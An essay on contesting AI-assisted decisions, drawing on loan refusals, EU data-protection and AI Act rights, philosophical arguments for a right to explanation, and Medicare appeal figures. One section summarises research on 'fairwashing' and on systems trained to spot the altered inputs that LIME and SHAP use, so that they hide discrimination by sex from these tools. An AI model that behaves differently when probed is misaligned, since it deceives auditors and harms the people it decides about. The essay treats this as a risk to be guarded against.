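Suppose the council votes on Thursday to approve the switch to chloramine without asking a chemist. The plumber is sure this is a mistake, but he knows no more chemistry than the councillor, and he doesn't trust the AI system or its supplier. He can still stop the switch if he can prove that half the houses on the east side have lead pipes and someone with authority is required to look at his proof.

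Contestability, the practical ability to get a wrong decision reviewed and reversed, doesn't depend on trust. A customer may have good reason to trust a bank that gets 99% of its decisions right, yet have no way to correct the one it got wrong about her. Another customer may think the bank is dishonest and still win her appeal within a week. A challenge doesn't require much understanding either. Someone who approves the water plan responsibly has to be satisfied with all of it, but the plumber needs only one important mistake that he can prove to challenge it.

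### The steps of a challenge

A challenge to an AI-assisted decision has roughly six steps, and an explanation helps more with some than with others.

1. Notice. The affected person learns that there is a decision and that an AI system had a part in it. An explanation that arrives with the decision can tell her this. One that she has to request can't, since she must already know there is something to ask about.
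2. Stated reasons. The decision-maker commits itself to particular grounds. Here the explanation does all the work.
3. A point to dispute. She finds a reason that is false, or that wouldn't support the decision even if it were true. This is much easier if the reasons mention facts about her own life or town.
4. Evidence. The explanation shows her what kind of evidence would count. Because the plan assumes few lead pipes, the plumber knows to photograph pipes and not to read up on ammonia.
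5. An independent reviewer. The explanation gives the reviewer a definite question to settle, but it can't make the reviewer independent.
6. Power to reverse. The explanation contributes nothing. If the reviewer can only write a critical letter, the water still changes.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps works 80% of the time for people with a good case. Only about 26% of them will get their decisions reversed (0.8 to the sixth power). Perfect explanations that made steps 2 and 3 certain would raise this to about 41%, and raising it further would require improving the other steps. A company could therefore give everyone excellent reasons and still leave most of its mistakes in place.

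A novice can also pass an explanation on to an expert. A resident who can't judge the two pages can email them to a chemist at the nearest university, who might notice within half an hour that they don't discuss lead solder. If the council had published only "switch to chloramine", the chemist would have had to redo the analysis to check it for mistakes.

Experiments on reliance measure how well a typical reader judges an answer, but a challenge to a public plan depends on the reader best placed to find a fault. Suppose 1 resident in 200 knows enough about the pipes to see that the plan's assumption is wrong. One reader picked at random will almost certainly miss the error, but if 1,000 residents read the pages, the chance that at least one of them notices is over 99%. A refused loan is harder to challenge, because usually only the applicant gets the letter and she has to find her own expert.

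Giving reasons also commits the decision-maker to claims that others can disprove. Once the council has adopted a plan that assumes few lead pipes, it can't easily reply that the pipes don't matter. A supplier that gave no reasons could answer every objection by saying the system had already taken it into account.

The commitment means little if the decision-maker can replace a refuted reason with a new one, and a language model can keep producing new ones. US administrative law has a rule against this. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge a federal agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it, not on better ones its lawyers think of later. Organizations that use AI would need a similar rule. They could still make a new decision for new reasons, but they would have to reopen the case to do so.

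### A refused loan

Rosa, a hairdresser in Lisbon, applies for a loan and her bank's AI system rejects her application. The bank writes: "If your income had been €36,000 instead of €30,000, we would have approved your application." Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and the bank can give one without revealing how the system works inside.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such statements for automated decisions. Their method looks for the smallest change that gets the result the applicant wanted, by finding the altered application x′ that minimizes

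λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the system's score for the altered application, y′ is the score the applicant needed, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two applications. λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the required score relative to keeping the change small. Wachter and colleagues discuss using the result to understand a decision, contest it, and alter future decisions.

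An explanation can serve one of these uses without serving another. Suppose the bank's system calculates Rosa's score by subtracting twice her debts from her income, both in thousands of euros. She needs 20 points. The bank has recorded her income as €30,000 and her debts as €8,000, so she scores 30 − 16 = 14. With an income of €36,000 she would have scored 20, so the bank's letter is accurate.

But Rosa owes only €4,000. The rest belongs to another woman with the same name, whose loan has ended up in Rosa's credit file. With the right figure, Rosa would have scored 22 and got the loan. The letter gives her no reason to suspect this. She may spend a year working Saturdays to reach €36,000 and qualify for a loan she should have had already.

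The bank could have written, just as truthfully, "If your debts had been €5,000 instead of €8,000, we would have approved your application." Rosa would have noticed the error and telephoned the same morning. Both letters describe the same system and the same refusal, but a program that looks for the smallest change won't necessarily choose the one that exposes the error. Several different counterfactuals, together with the figures the bank used, would help her much more than a single counterfactual.

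Researchers call a person's ability to get a better result by changing her own circumstances "recourse". For someone whose refusal was correct, it's probably the most useful thing an explanation can offer, though the bank may change its formula before Rosa gets her raise, and changing jobs to earn more may lower her score for job stability. But recourse accepts the decision. Contestability matters when the decision was wrong, because then the bank should be the one to change something.

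Even the second letter wouldn't tell Rosa whether the formula is any good. People who score 14 might repay as reliably as people who score 20, or debts might deserve half the weight they get. To find out, she would need the bank's repayment records, which no statement about her own application contains.

### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, helps Rosa somewhat. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may still make such a decision if, for instance, it is necessary for a contract with the person or the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, the company must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives Rosa access to "meaningful information about the logic involved"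 in such decisions.

Lawyers argued for years over whether those words include an explanation of an individual decision. The EU's Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025). According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. She had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good.

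The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of how the system had reached the result about her. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough, because she couldn't follow it. The court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation is meant to enable a person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

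Rosa's first letter seems to serve that purpose poorly. It tells her how a different income would have changed the result, but not that the bank thinks she owes €8,000, so she can't use it to challenge the actual mistake. If she also asks for her data, the GDPR requires the bank to give her the figure and entitles her to have it corrected.

Companies often reply that their scoring methods are trade secrets. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), the company must then disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses it. This suits novices like Rosa rather well, because the authority can hire somebody to examine source code that she couldn't do much with herself.

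The GDPR has two large gaps. The first is that a bank can avoid Article 22 if a loan officer really makes the decision and the score is only one consideration. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The second is that the human reviewer required by Article 22 can work for the bank. To get an independent review, Rosa has to complain to the data protection authority or sue. CK's case reached the Court of Justice in 2022 and wasn't decided until 2025. The ruling settled only what the agency had to explain, not whether the operator should have given her the phone contract.

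These rules may change because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them after the changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Under the current text (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), a person has this right when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

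Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part. But it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so in Rosa's case the GDPR would apply instead. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion article arguing that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. Article 86 also excludes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including the water supply. If the councillor's town were in the EU, its residents probably couldn't use Article 86 to ask about the chloramine.

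The right covers only an explanation. The consumer organization BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants official guidelines to connect it to the right to complain to a regulator under Article 85. BEUC also proposes that organizations explain decisions covered by the right without waiting for a request, and give reasons within a short time if they refuse to explain one. Both proposals are sensible because people rarely request an explanation when they don't know what to ask for.

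### Whether the 2026 changes postponed Article 86

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk AI, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment.

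Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amended nor postponed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the Act's general application date unchanged. Going by the text, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 may not yet do much in practice. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the provision that makes those systems high-risk has been postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the list already exists, and that lawmakers could have delayed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. Both readings are defensible, though the bank's seems slightly stronger.

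The European Union also exempted older systems. If a system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules take effect, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Read literally, the exemption would let a bank avoid Article 86 indefinitely by keeping its present scoring system.

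The postponement also covers Article 26(11), which creates a duty to tell people when a high-risk system is making or supporting decisions about them. Stanciu (2025) discusses this duty alongside Article 86. So even on the applicant's reading, she has a right to ask about an AI system before anyone has this duty to tell her about it. For now, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### The argument for a right to explanation

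Laws can create rights that people don't morally have, and can fail to protect ones they do. The most developed philosophical case for a moral right is by Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). One of her examples is Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. Some lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why. She follows T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do, which need justifying because they cost something. Her argument runs roughly like this:

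1. A limit on decision-makers is a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and has a tolerable cost.
2. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan their lives around the rules, and get mistakes corrected.
3. This interest is weighty in institutions that have power over people and that people can't reasonably avoid.
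4. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten it.
5. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
6. The cost of providing them is tolerable.
7. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The third premise sensibly limits the right to institutions people can't avoid, so nobody is owed an explanation of a film recommendation. Such an institution uses its power over a person legitimately only if she has some chance to follow its rules and correct its errors. Vredenburgh includes private institutions that distribute goods people can hardly do without, and bank loans are a plausible case. Rosa can choose another bank, but if all the banks buy their scores from the same agency, she'll get the same refusal.

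Vredenburgh asks for the rules, the reasons that justify them, and an account of what causes outcomes across the population, rather than counterfactuals about one application. She also wants experts to provide these explanations for free. For the bank, this might mean disclosing how heavily it counts debts, why, and which groups it refuses most often. A novice would get little from this on her own, so the experts are essential to the proposal.

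Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion from different premises. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a notice from the research group MINT, Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge start from trust between companies and the people whose data they use. They reject the idea that informed consent is complete once the customer clicks "agree".

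Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases. They think each popular version of the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They also object that people demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable ones in science and social policy.

The objection that explanations are superfluous targets the fifth premise. If a bank discriminates, an auditor with access to thousands of decisions will find out faster than any applicant with a letter. This seems right for patterns across many decisions. But no audit of the formula would reveal that half of Rosa's recorded debt is someone else's, because the formula worked as designed. Rosa is the one who knows what she owes, and she has to see the figure to object to it. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes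 only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Their claim is partly empirical, and errors in people's records don't seem obviously rare.

It's also possible that seeing the data would be enough. Rosa needed the debt figure and a person to telephone, and a bank could have given her both without explaining anything. A defender of the right can answer that she wouldn't have known the debt figure mattered without some explanation of the rule. But for many everyday errors, access to the data would give people most of what they need to challenge a decision, at a much lower cost.

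The objection that explanation is impossible is strongest for systems that weigh thousands of factors, because any account short enough to read will be inaccurate. Vredenburgh's proposal avoids part of this problem because it concerns rules and populations rather than the inner workings of each decision. If even those cannot be explained, an institution could use a simpler system, but that system may make more mistakes.

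Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 5 of every 100 deserving applicants and a simpler, explainable one wrongly refuses 8. The explainable system leaves fewer people wrongly refused only if challenges reverse more than 3 of its 8 errors, or 37.5%. If people challenge one wrongful refusal in ten and always win, about seven of the eight remain. So the harm from giving up accuracy to provide a right to explanation depends a good deal on how many people would use that right.

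The complaint about double standards is stronger against legislators than against Vredenburgh. Her argument covers any institution whose rules people can't see, whether or not it uses computers, and she opens the paper with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. never learns what crime he's accused of. A law is harder to defend if it gives Rosa an explanation when software refuses her a loan but not when a tired loan officer does.

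### Explanations that conceal the real grounds

A right to explanation also gives organizations a motive to supply explanations that will survive a challenge. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described "fairwashing", in which a company searches for a simple set of rules that matches most of its system's decisions but looks fairer than the system is. The company can then present those rules as the explanation. Few individual recipients would notice, since the rules match the decisions most of them received.

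Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to deceive LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that list the factors behind a decision. These tools feed the system many altered versions of a real case and measure how its answers change. The altered versions often look odd, such as one that combines a student's age with a pensioner's work history, so a dishonest company can train its system to recognize them. One of the researchers' systems sorted real loan customers purely by sex but applied a harmless rule to cases that looked altered. The tools then often reported the harmless factor as the important one.

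Explanations that hide such grounds can also mislead people with relevant training. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani gave people with a background in law or criminal justice explanations of a system that used race and gender to make bail decisions. Participants were much more likely to trust the system when the explanation left those factors out.

These experiments show that a determined company could deliberately give misleading explanations, but they don't measure how many companies do. Most misleading explanations probably come from organizations that believe them, as the tests of faithfulness suggest. It makes no difference to Rosa whether the bank believes its explanation. If the bank refused her because she's a woman but its letter gives her income as the reason, she'll dispute the income figure, find that it's correct and give up.

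A regulator can still catch the bank by resubmitting realistic applications with only the sex changed, since the system can't easily distinguish them from real ones. The letter then becomes useful as a written record of the bank's false reason. But the regulator has to suspect the bank first, and a respectable explanation makes suspicion less likely.

### Feeling fairly treated

People seem to like getting reasons. A 2024 experiment presented 4,250 participants with three kinds of public decision, made by humans or by machines. Giving reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fairer. When the reasons were individualized enough, participants rated automated decisions almost as fair as human ones.

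In a 2023 study, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to consider an automated loan decision, and tried to separate the effects of explanations, appeals and human oversight. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. It makes sense that a right of appeal would do something an explanation can't, since an applicant may fully understand a refusal and still want somebody to reconsider it.

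These studies measured perceptions of fairness, which can rise whether or not a decision is right. If Rosa gets a courteous letter about her income and concludes that the bank treated her fairly, she won't appeal, and the wrong debt will stay in her file. An agency that judged its letters by how fair people found them, or by how few people complained, might easily choose the ones that best hide its mistakes.

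A more useful experiment would include decisions that the researchers knew to be wrong. They could vary the letters and count how many people with good and bad cases challenged the decision, and how many in each group won. Explanations that support contestability should increase challenges from people with good cases much more than from people with bad ones.

### When few people appeal

The largest set of real figures comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. They often require "prior authorization", meaning the insurer has to approve a treatment before the patient gets it. Some insurers use AI to review requests for approval. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organization KFF,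 gives the most recent appeal rate.

Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials (about 470,000) and left roughly 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials (about 380,000), or about 9% of all denials.

The unchallenged denials may have been wrong less than 80% of the time, because people presumably appeal more often when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to do the paperwork. But even if only 20% of the unchallenged denials would have failed on review, that would be about 730,000, almost twice as many as the insurers reversed.

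A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In such a case the best explanation would be very short, such as "We need the scan from 3 March." A patient could act on it without medical knowledge and get the treatment approved without disputing anyone's judgement.

Newer figures suggest that the reviewer matters. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025:

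| Type of insurance | Requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Automatic outside review if the insurer upholds a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care (mostly for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% | No |
| Plans from the federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% | No |

A US government watchdog has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more carefully because any denial they uphold automatically goes to an independent body. This is plausible, and it would mean that outside reviewers can improve decisions in cases they never read. But the three groups of patients differ in age, health and the treatments they need, so we can't tell from these figures whether it is true. Differences between companies are just as large. Within Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente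 reversed 40%. The 67% also doesn't show a fall from 80.7% the year before, because the two KFF analyses cover different insurers and kinds of request.

These figures show that a right to appeal can correct hundreds of thousands of decisions a year while leaving most denials untested. They don't measure the effect of explanations, because the data don't record which denials involved AI, what reasons patients received or whether patients understood them. People may fail to appeal because the letter was vague, they were too ill, they assumed they would lose, or their doctor found another treatment.

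California Insider's *Medicare Advantage denials hit six year high* reports that since January 2026 insurers have had to give specific reasons whenever they deny prior authorization. If appeals rise this year, the new reasons may be part of the cause, but the appeal rate had already risen from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, before the requirement began. An insurer could test the effect of specific reasons more reliably by sending a randomly chosen half of its patients a letter that names the exact requirement they failed to meet and the document that would satisfy it. Outside doctors could then review a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.
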